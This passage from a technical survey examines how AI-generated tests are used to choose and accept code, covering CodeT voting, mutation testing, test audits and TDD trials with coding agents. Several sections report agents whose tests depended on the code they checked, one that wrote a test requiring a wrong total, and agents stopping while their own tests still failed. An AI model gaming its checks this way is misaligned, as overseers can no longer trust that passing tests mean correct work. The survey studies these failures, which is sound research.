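These gains are an upper bound, as Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated user took its answers from the reference solution, the same program that defined success on the benchmark. It never misread a test, lost patience or struggled to work out a hard result such as the hundredth prime number. Real users have no such program, and the participants' trouble with [1,2,4,6] suggests how much of the gain they might lose.

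### Letting programs and tests vote: CodeT

If nobody is available to answer, a system can look for agreement instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write both the programs and the tests. CodeT runs all the tests on all the programs and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. The group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass:

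$$f(S) = |S_x| \times |S_y|$$

CodeT then returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model has written ten programs and twenty tests for the duplicates request. Five tests use sorted lists with no repeats, so every program passes them. Ten require the program to keep one copy of each repeated number. The other five require it to remove every copy, and in two of these the correct result happens to be in ascending order.

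| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Drops repeated numbers | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Drops repeated numbers and sorts | 1 | 7 | 7 |

CodeT scores each group of programs by multiplying the number of programs by the number of generated tests they pass, which can correct a bias in the tests. In one HumanEval task, programs must check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. Thirty programs got the boundary wrong and passed 226 tests, while 61 correct programs passed 218. Ranking by tests passed would have put the incorrect group first, but it scored 6,780 against 13,298 for the correct group, so CodeT chose a correct program.

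With the strongest Codex model of the time, CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Those scores are long out of date, but researchers still compare new methods with CodeT, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. A shared misreading breaks both assumptions. In the table, the programs that keep one copy score 90 whether or not the shop wants that. If it wants only the one-time buyers, CodeT selects the wrong program, and drawing more programs and tests from the same model will only raise that program's score.

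Chen and colleagues found this in practice. One task is to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". The programs that ranked first added up the whole list instead of its first and last numbers. With one Codex model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program that was not in the top group. The researchers attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

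Newer methods refine the vote. In Taherkhani and colleagues' tool, a model first writes only the test inputs, then completes each test several times, and the tool keeps the most frequent version. The tool then selects a program by a vote similar to CodeT's and discards the tests that this program fails. *DuET* (2026) takes a majority vote on the expected output itself, using results from generated code and from pseudocode that a model works through.

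Taherkhani and colleagues' filtering raised the share of correct tests to between 84% and 91% and discarded only 4% to 11% of the correct ones. That is a large improvement, but the share is still too low for an acceptance check. If one test in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, 65% of ten-test suites contain at least one wrong test, and a correct program will fail each of those suites.

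### When code and tests share a mistake

The more often different programs fail together, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a result is correct. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) measured shared failures in 48 implementations by coding agents. The programs failed together in 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. The researchers traced the faults to a small set of weaknesses in the specification. A majority vote among several programs still reduced failures, so agreement is still useful evidence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that programs written by different people also fail together.

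*Verification Trap*, from October 2026, deliberately gave the same false premise, for example that the input list is sorted, to the model that wrote the 64 candidate programs for each task and the one that wrote the tests. The hidden tests stayed the same. Over eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the share of tasks that ended with a correct program fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Part of the drop occurred because the model wrote fewer correct programs, but the share of tasks in which a correct program was available and the tests favoured a wrong one also rose, by 4.3 points.

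The premise made unsorted lists less common in the tests, although they are the obvious way to catch a program that relies on sorted input. In the tests that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for HumanEval+, 40.6% of the lists were unsorted without the premise and 21.8% with it. When a true but irrelevant sentence replaced the premise, the figure was 41.8%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

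In one HumanEval task, the chosen program looked for the first even number in a list and treated all later numbers as even too. None of the generated tests contained a list that mixed odd and even numbers after the first even one. One of the 64 candidate programs checked every number, but it was not chosen.

When the researchers kept the same programs and removed the premise only from the test writer's prompt, wrong choices of this kind fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the model that wrote the tests. Evidence from outside the shared premise helped more than additional tests did. In one setting, the original tests led to a correct choice in 77.0% of tasks, extra tests from the same source in 78.0%, and a separate check of the programs' robustness, which did not rely on the premise, in up to 82.4%.

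The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen models from 2024, so stronger models may flag such a premise more often. But because the premise was part of the request, a program that relied on it broke no rule given to the model, and a test derived from the same text would be unlikely to expose the mistake. Somebody would have to look at the real data, such as the shop's unsorted customer file, to notice it.

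### Measuring soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. In a gate, unsound tests cause false rejections and incomplete tests cause false passes. Neither property is easy to establish for all inputs, but Lahiri describes a way to estimate both from a set of inputs with known correct outputs. The specification is sound on that set if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a tool changes each output and counts the changed outputs that the specification rejects:

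$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{changed outputs rejected}}{\text{all changed outputs}}$$

In the duplicates postcondition, the first loop rejects numbers that the input repeats, the second rejects results with numbers missing, and a later version also checks the order. All three forms accept the correct pair [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,3,4]. They differ on changed outputs:

| Changed output | First loop only | Both loops | Both loops and order |
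|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1,3] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,3,1] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Completeness | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The last column is best only if order matters. If the shop doesn't care about order, [4,3,1] is a correct output and the strictest version is unsound. Using the measure therefore requires deciding which changes are errors, and the changes should resemble mistakes that people and models make.

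This method can find gaps that experts miss. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Across the evaluation, the automated check also found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

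A team can run the check before anyone writes the code, but they need correct outputs to run it. For a new feature, the user has to supply those outputs.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors in code. A tool takes a program that passes the tests, makes one small change, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and runs the tests again. The changed program is called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

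The condition in `drop_repeated` is `numbers.count(x) == 1`. Five mutants of it behave like this:

| Condition | [3,1,2] should give [3,1,2] | [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] |
|---|---|---|
| `count != 1` | [] (killed) | [2,2] (killed) |
| `count == 2` | [] (killed) | [2,2] (killed) |
| `count < 1` | [] (killed) | [] (killed) |
| `count >= 1` | [3,1,2] (survives) | [1,2,3,2,4] (killed) |
| `count <= 1` | [3,1,2] (survives) | [1,3,4] (survives) |

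The first test kills three of the five mutants. The fourth survives because the test's list has no repeats, so the programmer knows to add an input that has them. The second test kills four. No test can kill the last mutant, because every number in a list occurs there at least once, so `<= 1` and `== 1` always give the same result here. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant, and someone may have to examine the code to recognise it.

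Coverage alone would not distinguish these tests, since each runs the function's only line. In Taherkhani and colleagues' experiments, the filtered tests from GPT-5-mini ran 87% of the code on one benchmark but killed only 61% of the mutants.

Mutation testing can show that a test suite is too weak, but it cannot confirm the expected results, and even a perfect score can mislead. The second test kills every mutant in the table that any test could kill, but it still accepts the program that sorts its result, because small changes to an operator do not imitate an added feature or a misread request. The score also depends on the program the tool mutates. If that program is `keep_one_copy`, and the tests expect one copy of each number, they may kill every mutant and still enforce the wrong reading of the request.

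### Audits of generated tests

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) asked experienced programmers to review tests that a model had written for 300 Python samples. The tests were meant to select good programs as training data for another model. The reviewers found that only 21% of the tests were both correct and complete, meaning that they covered the whole problem. The most common weakness was missing cases, which affected the 53.6% that were correct but incomplete. Most of the rest were wrong.

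The experts then wrote their own tests for the same programs. The verdicts from these tests hardly agreed with those from the generated tests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Between junior and senior experts, it was 0.77. Counting only samples whose generated tests the experts had judged correct raised the kappa between expert and generated tests to just 0.09, so wrong expected results cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

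The errors went in both directions. Of the programs that the generated tests refused, 49% passed the junior experts' tests, so nearly half of these refusals were probably mistakes. This figure is a share of refused programs, whereas the false rejection rate r used earlier is a share of all correct programs. When Gureja and colleagues required programs to pass more of the generated tests in a related experiment, the hardest problems disappeared from the selection fastest. A gate may therefore refuse correct code most often on the hardest problems. The tests came from a simple prompt and an early 2025 model, so current models should do better.

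Careful human work does not remove the problem, as the 28 defects in the tests for rebuilt software show. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports that the researchers found some of them by solving each task exactly as the specification prescribed and checking whether the result passed. This exposed four numerical limits that the prescribed method could not meet.

Agreement among models exposed other defects. Three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that contradicted the reference program, which applied a scale factor missing from the specification. In another task, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. Before measuring the area, it had repaired a polygon whose sides crossed, while the grading code had not. The researchers therefore investigate when models agree on an answer that differs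 from the expected result, rather than assuming that the expected result is wrong.

Only two of the 28 defects let wrong work pass. One was a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases, so a program with 12 correct circuit designs out of 13 passed, although the thirteenth had a proven error. The other was in a test of a fluid-flow simulation. The test accepted the error measure that the program reported, when it should have calculated the error from the program's output. As a result, a 134-line program passed without simulating anything, by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero.

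## Whether tests written before the code catch more errors

The advice to write tests first combines three claims. The first is that a test's expected results should not come from the code it checks. The second is that the tests should exist before the code does. The third is that the programmer or agent should write one small test and make it pass before writing the next, as in Beck's cycle.

A programmer can follow any of these practices without the others. A tester who reads only the requirement can write independent tests a week after someone else has finished the code. An agent that writes twenty tests before it starts coding puts the tests first but doesn't work in small steps. An agent that has already planned a wrong solution can write its test first and still build the mistake into the test. Liang and colleagues add that preparing tests first shows only the order of the work, not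 that anyone saw the relevant test fail. Many experiments change two or three of these practices at once, so a result for "TDD" may not show which of them made the difference.

### Tests written without sight of the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied the independence of tests from the code they check. They first collected faulty programs. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that often need outside libraries. The researchers dropped programs that crashed, leaving only silent functional errors, and programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they kept the remaining faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

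A model then wrote tests in one of two settings. In the first, the conversation already contained the request and the faulty program when the user asked for tests, as often happens with a coding assistant. In the second, a new conversation contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference implementation.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models. The gap did not seem to depend on reasoning ability, since it was about 14 points for both GPT-5-mini, which reasoned before answering, and DeepSeek, which did not.

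The better setting, which Konstantinou and colleagues call a "test-driven workflow", has an advantage because the tests are written independently of the code. Writing the tests first is one way to achieve this, since a model can't copy from code that doesn't exist yet. Writing them in a fresh conversation that contains only the requirement works just as well, even after the code is finished. The result therefore supports keeping the code away from whoever writes the tests, and supports writing tests first only as a way to do that.

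When the researchers added the faulty code to the description in a fresh conversation, detection fell by 13.2 points on average. When they gave the model only the code, it fell by 15.1. The two results did not differ significantly, so a model that can see the code apparently makes little use of the description. Asking models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests afterwards did not help, as detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. On MBPP, even tests written from three deliberately weakened versions of each description had detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests written from a description with the code attached.

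Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and then checked its own work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the larger set detected fewer faults. In both main settings, the tests ran at least 95% of the lines, and each model's coverage differed between the two by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

The difference probably comes from the expected results in the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues separately counted the faults that tests triggered. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program and the reference give different outputs, whatever result the test expects. Suppose the faulty `remove_duplicates` also sorts its result, although the shop wants the original order. A model that reads this code may well choose the input [4,2,3,2,1], which triggers the fault, and then write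 [1,3,4] as the expected result because the code returns that. This test accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one. In the experiment, tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that these tests probably had better assertions, though they did not measure the assertions' correctness directly.

### What the gap is worth in a gate

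The formula for an acceptance gate shows how much an 11-point gap matters. Suppose again that 70% of a model's programs are correct and that the tests reject none of them. Tests that detect 25% of faults let 75% of the wrong programs through, and tests that detect 14% let 86% through:

| Out of 1,000 programs | No gate | Tests written after the faulty code | Tests from the description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
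| Correct programs accepted | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 300 | 258 | 225 |
| Correct share of accepted code | 70.0% | 73.1% | 75.7% |

Tests written independently of the code catch nearly twice as many faults as tests that are not, but they raise the share of accepted code that is correct by only 2.6 percentage points, because both sets of tests miss most faults.

The researchers chose these faults because they were hard to catch, so the detection rates in the table are not a forecast. An ordinary batch of wrong programs includes many that fail almost any test. Suppose only a fifth of the 300 wrong programs are as hard to catch as those in the experiment, and either set of tests catches all the others. The gate then accepts 45 wrong programs with tests written from the description and about 52 with tests written after the code, so 94.0% or 93.1% of the accepted code is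 correct. The gap shrinks to less than one percentage point, but it could be larger if tests written after the code also miss some of the easier faults, which the experiment does not measure.

The assumption of no false rejections is also generous, because a test counted towards the 25% only if it passed on the reference implementation. A team without a reference implementation has to run all its tests, including those with wrong expected results, which Taherkhani and colleagues found to be common.

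Seeing the code may help when the code is correct, since an expected result copied from a correct program is also correct. Konstantinou and colleagues used only faulty programs, so their experiment measured the harm from seeing the code but couldn't have detected this benefit. Faulty code is the more important case for an acceptance check, because a test that repeats what the code does can't reject it.

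### Putting the tests first

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for writing tests first. They argue that writing runnable tests makes a model spell out the inputs, outputs and edge cases before it commits to a solution. Their agent explores a project, writes tests for a missing function, then writes the function and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent may change the code, the test or both. If everything passes, the software prompts the agent to add stronger tests, and the agent can continue or stop. The process ends after at most ten rounds.

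Yu and colleagues tried this on RepoEval, a benchmark that includes 455 functions from eight Python projects. They scored the agent's code with the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. With GPT-5-mini, TDD-Agent solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 61.3% for mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose coding agent. The figures were 90.8% and 84.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 59.3% and 53.0% with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. When limited to five rounds, TDD-Agent still solved more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with all three models, using roughly as many tokens.

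To find the source of the gain, the researchers removed parts of the method:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, no tests or revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Tests first, then code, one round | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, agent may revise only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| No tests, agent reviews and revises the code | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
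| Tests first, agent may revise both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first added only 1.5 to 2.9 points, or 7 to 13 of 455 functions. Most of the gain came from revising tests and code together. With two of the three models, an agent that only reviewed its own code did better than one that had tests but could not correct those tests. The lead over mini-SWE-agent is not all due to tests either, because with GPT-5-mini the version without any tests was already seven points ahead.

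A simpler experiment on 224 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench gave a similar result. The model only had to write tests before the code in its answer. Removing that instruction lowered the share of correct programs by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Writing tests first seems to help a little, probably by making the model consider the requirement more closely.

The table has no version where the code comes first and the agent then revises code and tests together, so we can't tell how much the order contributes to the largest gain. The results therefore support joint revision more clearly than they support writing the tests first.

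Revising tests and code together has a drawback if the tests are meant to serve as a gate. The first tests are independent of the code, but by the second round the agent can see the code while it edits them. On average, the edits improved the tests over the rounds, with more suites passing on the reference code and mutation scores rising. But most of the programs that failed the projects' hidden tests had passed the agent's own, so a gate built from the agent's tests would have accepted them. Yu and colleagues describe such tests and code as consistent with each other but incomplete.

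The models also differed in when they stopped. DeepSeek seldom stopped after the tests first passed, and it gained the most from further rounds. Qwen sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing. An agent's decision to stop is therefore not a reliable sign that the code is finished, even when the agent wrote its tests first.

### One small test at a time

Böckeler (2026), in *TDD inside the agent loop*, tried the full TDD cycle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python programs for three tasks: checking medical appointment codes, turning raw records into a report, and running a shop's loyalty points. Some runs followed detailed TDD instructions, with one failing test at a time, and others had none. All runs had to reach at least 80% coverage, so the trial compares ways of testing rather than testing with no testing. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the results without being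 told how the agent had produced them.

| Task | Tests per program without TDD | Tests per program with TDD | Mutation score without TDD | Mutation score with TDD | Tokens with TDD, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58–61 | 20–21 | 90–92% | 93–94% | 8.5 times |
| Medium | 75–107 | 25–51 | 84–90% | 77–90% | 3.0 times |
| Larger | 69–74 | 21–22 | 87–89% | 85–86% | 4.9 times |

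In four of the five batches, the program that Opus ranked first was written without TDD. Mutation scores showed no clear advantage for either method. The agents that worked in small steps wrote far fewer tests, but on the small task those tests killed a slightly larger share of the mutants.

The token counts exaggerate the difference in price because they include the earlier conversation again at every turn, and providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Böckeler treats the multipliers as rough. In two further runs in one batch, the agent wrote its tests first but didn't take small steps. These runs used about 40% fewer tokens on average than the runs without TDD, and Opus ranked them second and fifth out of six. With so few runs, the saving may be chance, but the high token use evidently came from the many small steps rather than from writing the tests first.

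Böckeler warns that the sample is very small, and the count of five batches overstates its size because all three batches for the medium task reuse the same two programs written without TDD. Opus ranked the one with 75 tests above the other in the first batch but below it in the next two. It first found no correctness bugs in that program, then later reported that some inputs crash it. Its judgments are therefore too inconsistent to establish small differences in quality. Its rankings also reflect more than correctness. On the larger task, Opus found no bugs in one of the TDD programs but ranked it third, partly for its loosely structured data.

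The individual failures are more informative than the rankings. In some TDD runs, the agent skipped the step where the test should fail, or wrote more code than the current test needed, so the next test passed immediately. Some tests, though written before the code, ran the program a second time to compute their expected result, so they depended on the code they were checking and could hardly fail. In one report program, the agent added a headcount to a dollar total and wrote a test that required the wrong total.

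After reading the run records, Opus suggested that the designs were weaker because agents working one test at a time tended to keep whatever structure the first test had led to. They also left out behaviour that their tests didn't cover. Agents without TDD instructions planned the whole program first, including its data types and edge cases. When Böckeler changed the instructions to stress design and refactoring, one of the two new programs ranked first in its batch and the other ranked last.

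Böckeler objects more broadly that small steps were meant for people. Having to write the test first makes a programmer stop and consider how others will use the code, whereas an agent can plan the code and write the test at the same time. A failing test is good evidence only if someone checks why it failed. Nobody did in this trial, because the same agent wrote the test, saw it fail and carried on. The objection is weaker when a person writes the scenarios or reviews each failing test, as Böckeler notes some teams do.

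Tornhill (2026), in *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, reaches a similar view after 25 years of using TDD. Tornhill had valued TDD mainly as a way to design software, with low-level checking as a side effect, and credits it for a radar system that worked when installed, saving two weeks of planned integration. When Tornhill began working with agents in September 2025, he kept the same tight loop and used passing unit tests to mark progress. This worked but brought no real benefit except perhaps faster coding, which had never been the bottleneck. Tornhill concludes that steps sized for human thinking take away much of what an agent offers. This is one programmer's experience without measurements, and it counts against small steps but not against independent tests.

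A larger trial also counts against telling agents to use TDD. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (August 2026), Dan Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for Zstd, a file compression format, from its published specification. One prompt had no extra instruction, and each of the others added one, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use property-based testing". Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort settings and scored it by the share of programs that passed every hidden test. The prompt with no extra instruction scored well above average, and the TDD prompt scored poorly.

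The reason may be how the agents applied the techniques more than the techniques themselves. Luu found that the agents had mostly written their usual tests under a new name. For example, to test a feature that reads four streams of data, an agent supplied four identical streams, so the test would have missed any mix-up between them even if the agent had written it before the code.

GPT-6 Astra passes every hidden test on this task in over 99% of runs, so the task can no longer separate the methods. Luu's follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, therefore uses a much larger task, writing a version of the document converter Pandoc, with 25 runs per instruction. The newer model used testing techniques more competently, and many instructions now beat the plain prompt, but TDD again did worse. Programs from the TDD runs also tended to score lower on the hidden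 tests than their visible test scores would suggest.

Luu considers whether many small tests lead an agent to satisfy particular cases and miss the general rule, but points out that another instruction that produced many small tests did not have this effect. Luu also warns that the results are very uncertain and that trivial changes of wording can alter such results. Because the instruction named TDD as a whole, the trials can't separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of working in small steps. They do show that simply telling an agent to use TDD does not replace well-chosen inputs, even with a current model.

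### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents also write tests when nobody prescribes a method. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by six models at the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Models that created test files more often did not consistently solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 created them in 83.6% and solved the most issues, 74.4%.

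Different models vary in too many ways for this to show what the tests contribute, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them:

| Model | Changed instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
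| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests are useless. Both models told to stop writing tests solved slightly fewer issues, and Kimi's results are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Each model attempted each issue only once under each instruction, so much of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

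The contents of the test files help explain why the files matter so little. For every model with enough test files to compare, lines that print a value outnumbered assertions. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such lines and 5 assertions per issue. Printed values show the agent what the program does, but printing a value doesn't make a test fail when the value is wrong. The agents in these runs could also test their code without writing new test files, by running the project's existing tests or checking a result directly from the command line.

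The study therefore concerns whether agents should write new tests at all, not independence, order or step size. It gives little reason to have an agent write many tests for its own use. It doesn't weaken the case for using independent tests to decide whether to accept the finished code, since the benchmark itself uses hidden tests of that kind to evaluate every attempt.

Many teams pass on their testing method through a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads before it starts work. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public skills on ten tasks each, with and without the skill, using four combinations of agent and model. A task's score is the percentage of its checks that the finished work passes. Across all the skills, the average rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Two of the skills teach TDD, one of them for Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications.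 They changed the scores by these numbers of points:

| Skill | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | Codex, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tdd-workflow | +0.3 | −1.8 | +13.0 | −3.4 | +2.1 |
| springboot-tdd | 0.0 | −15.7 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −4.0 |

Neither average is statistically significant. With ten tasks, one task going from full marks to none moves a score by ten points, so the two large figures may depend on one or two tasks. Kimi-K2.6 gained 13 points from the general TDD skill in one agent and lost about 2 in another. A TDD skill also covers both order and step size, so these results can't separate their effects, and Liang and colleagues point out that giving an agent a procedure doesn't show that the agent followed it. These results are too mixed to count for or against any of the three claims.

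One testing skill did have a large effect, because it led one model to install a missing tool and run the tests. The tool was Vitest, which runs tests for JavaScript projects and was not installed in the starting copy of the project. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed what it needed in only four of the ten tasks and handed in the rest without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed Vitest and ran the relevant tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations already installed Vitest in nine or ten of the tasks without the skill, and it brought them no consistent benefit.

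## How much tests improve the code that models write

Giving a model tests usually raises the share of its programs that are correct, for several possible reasons. The tests may contain information that the request left out, failed tests may lead to further attempts, or the surrounding software may use the tests to discard wrong programs. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that comparing results with and without tests cannot separate such causes.

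An average score cannot show the benefit of refusing wrong code, because a benchmark counts both a refused program and a wrong one as failures. For example, the earlier gate raised the correct share of accepted code from 70% to 88.1%, but it would lower the average score from 70% to 66.5% because it also refused 35 correct programs out of 1,000. A higher average must therefore come from better information, further attempts or a choice among several programs. To measure the effect of refusal, researchers have to count the wrong programs that pass the visible tests.

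### Single functions

In 2024, Mathews and Nagappan reported the gain from supplying tests separately from the gain from repairing failures. The model first received only the problem description. If its program failed, it tried again with the visible tests in the prompt, and if that failed too, it entered the repair loop. People had written the visible tests, and hidden tests decided the final scores:

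| Model and tasks | Description only | After adding tests | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP | 69.7% | 82.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 78.7% | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChef | 23.0% | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP | 46.4% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval | 62.2% | 75.6% | 84.2% |

On the short functions of MBPP and HumanEval, the tests in the prompt contributed more than the repairs. On CodeChef, a set of 1,100 competitive programming problems, the repairs contributed slightly more. Part of the gain came simply from showing the model how the tests would call the function, because in some MBPP tasks the first program had the right logic but the wrong function signature.

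The design makes the tests look somewhat better than they were. Only failed problems moved on to the next stage, so each stage could add successes but never remove any. If the model solved a problem from the description alone but would have failed it after seeing the tests, that failure was never counted. In a separate experiment, the model failed some problems it had solved before when Mathews and Nagappan supplied more and more tests. The second column of results also includes the benefit of a second attempt, although this was probably small because the researchers used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. The scores are out of date, since both models are more than two years old.

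### Classes, web pages and repositories

A class bundles several functions, or methods, that share data, so the methods have to work together as well as separately. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write 100 Python classes. Each model first worked out how the methods depend on each other, then wrote them one at a time. The prompt for each method included its tests, usually four, and the model could repair the method up to three times. Hidden tests checked whether the whole class was correct.

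The share of fully correct classes was 12 to 26 percentage points higher than with the best of three ways of writing the class from its description alone. It rose from 45% to 71% for gpt-oss-120B and from 59% to 71% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to writing each method against its tests, since the models needed few repairs. Their counts support this for gpt-oss-120B: only 12 of its 100 classes needed any repair, so repairs can explain at most 12 of the 26 points. For each of the other seven models, the number of classes that needed repair was at least as large as the gain, so repairs could account for all of it.

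The tests were also better than most teams could expect to have before the code exists. The researchers wrote them for a benchmark that already had a reference implementation, and the tests ran 98.7% of its lines on average. Before the experiment, the researchers had also corrected faulty descriptions and tests in the benchmark. Those corrections alone raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 25% to 57% when it wrote each class in one go, a larger gain than any model got from the test-driven method.

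In *Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025), the prompt contained only tests and an instruction to write code that passes them, with no task description. The benchmark consists of 1,000 small web pages, such as one for adding a comment to a blog post. People thought up each scenario, and a GPT model turned it into two tests, for example one in which the server accepts the comment and one in which the request fails. Scores ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3 8B to 95.2% for o1-preview, the best of 19 models.

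These scores measure how well models work from tests, but not how much the tests help, because no model received the same task in prose. The only tests were the ones in the prompt, so a page written just to satisfy them would get full marks. When Cui combined two pages into one task with four tests, o1-preview's score fell to 65.2%. In one task it passed three tests but ignored the fourth, which required the words "Internal Server Error", although it had solved both halves separately. Models can evidently overlook requirements in tests as well as in prose.

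Cui also altered failed tests to fit the generated pages, for example by changing the expected label of a button. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate from 30.2% to 88.5% of the tasks. Many of its pages apparently worked but used different wording or an older version of a library. Whether those pages should have failed the original tests depends on whether a user would care about such differences.

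*TENET* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes functions inside existing projects, starting from tests that the project's developers wrote. The agent selects a small but varied set of tests, uses it to find relevant code elsewhere in the project, and revises the function when tests fail. It outperformed strong competing methods on the RepoCod and RepoEval benchmarks. Because the agent combines test selection, better search and repeated repair, its lead doesn't show what the tests contributed. Existing tests can also serve mainly to keep changes from breaking working code. TDAD, for example, points an agent to the tests its change may affect. Using tests this way need not raise the share of issues solved.

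### Whole web applications

Customers who order a web application usually provide a description but no tests. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents TDDev, a system that derives acceptance tests from the description, runs them in a browser and turns the failures into repair instructions.

TDDev first prompts a model to list the distinct behaviours that the description requires or implies, and to write one test for each. Each test consists of a feature, a list of steps and an expected result that a user could see. For "post a product", the steps might be to enter the product's name and click a button, and the expected result is that the product appears on the homepage. The user reviews these tests before the coding agent starts work.

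Once the agent has built the application, TDDev starts it and opens it in a browser. A model acts as the tester, because each generated application has its own buttons, labels and menus, so a fixed test script wouldn't work. The model reads a structured description of the current page, writes the next browser command, looks at the result and repeats this until it can decide on a pass, a partial pass or a failure. After a failure, TDDev gives the coding agent a report of the steps that worked, the step that failed and what the page showed. If a login form has no submit button, for instance, the report records that the email and password fields were present and the button was missing.

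The researchers compared three ways of using this loop:

- **Incremental:** The agent builds one feature at a time and has up to five rounds to make its test pass without breaking earlier features.
- **Whole project:** The agent builds the entire application, then tests and repairs it as a whole for up to five rounds.
- **Agentic:** The agent has the testing tools and decides for itself when to use them and when to stop.

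The baseline agent received the same description and the same tests, but it had no testing tools and handed in its first version. All agents worked on 20 applications drawn at random from WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 web application tasks. Two agents took part, a very simple one and OpenCode, a full-featured open-source agent. The score is the average percentage of tests that an application passes, with a partial pass counting half:

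| Agent and model | Tester in the loop | Baseline | Incremental | Whole project | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
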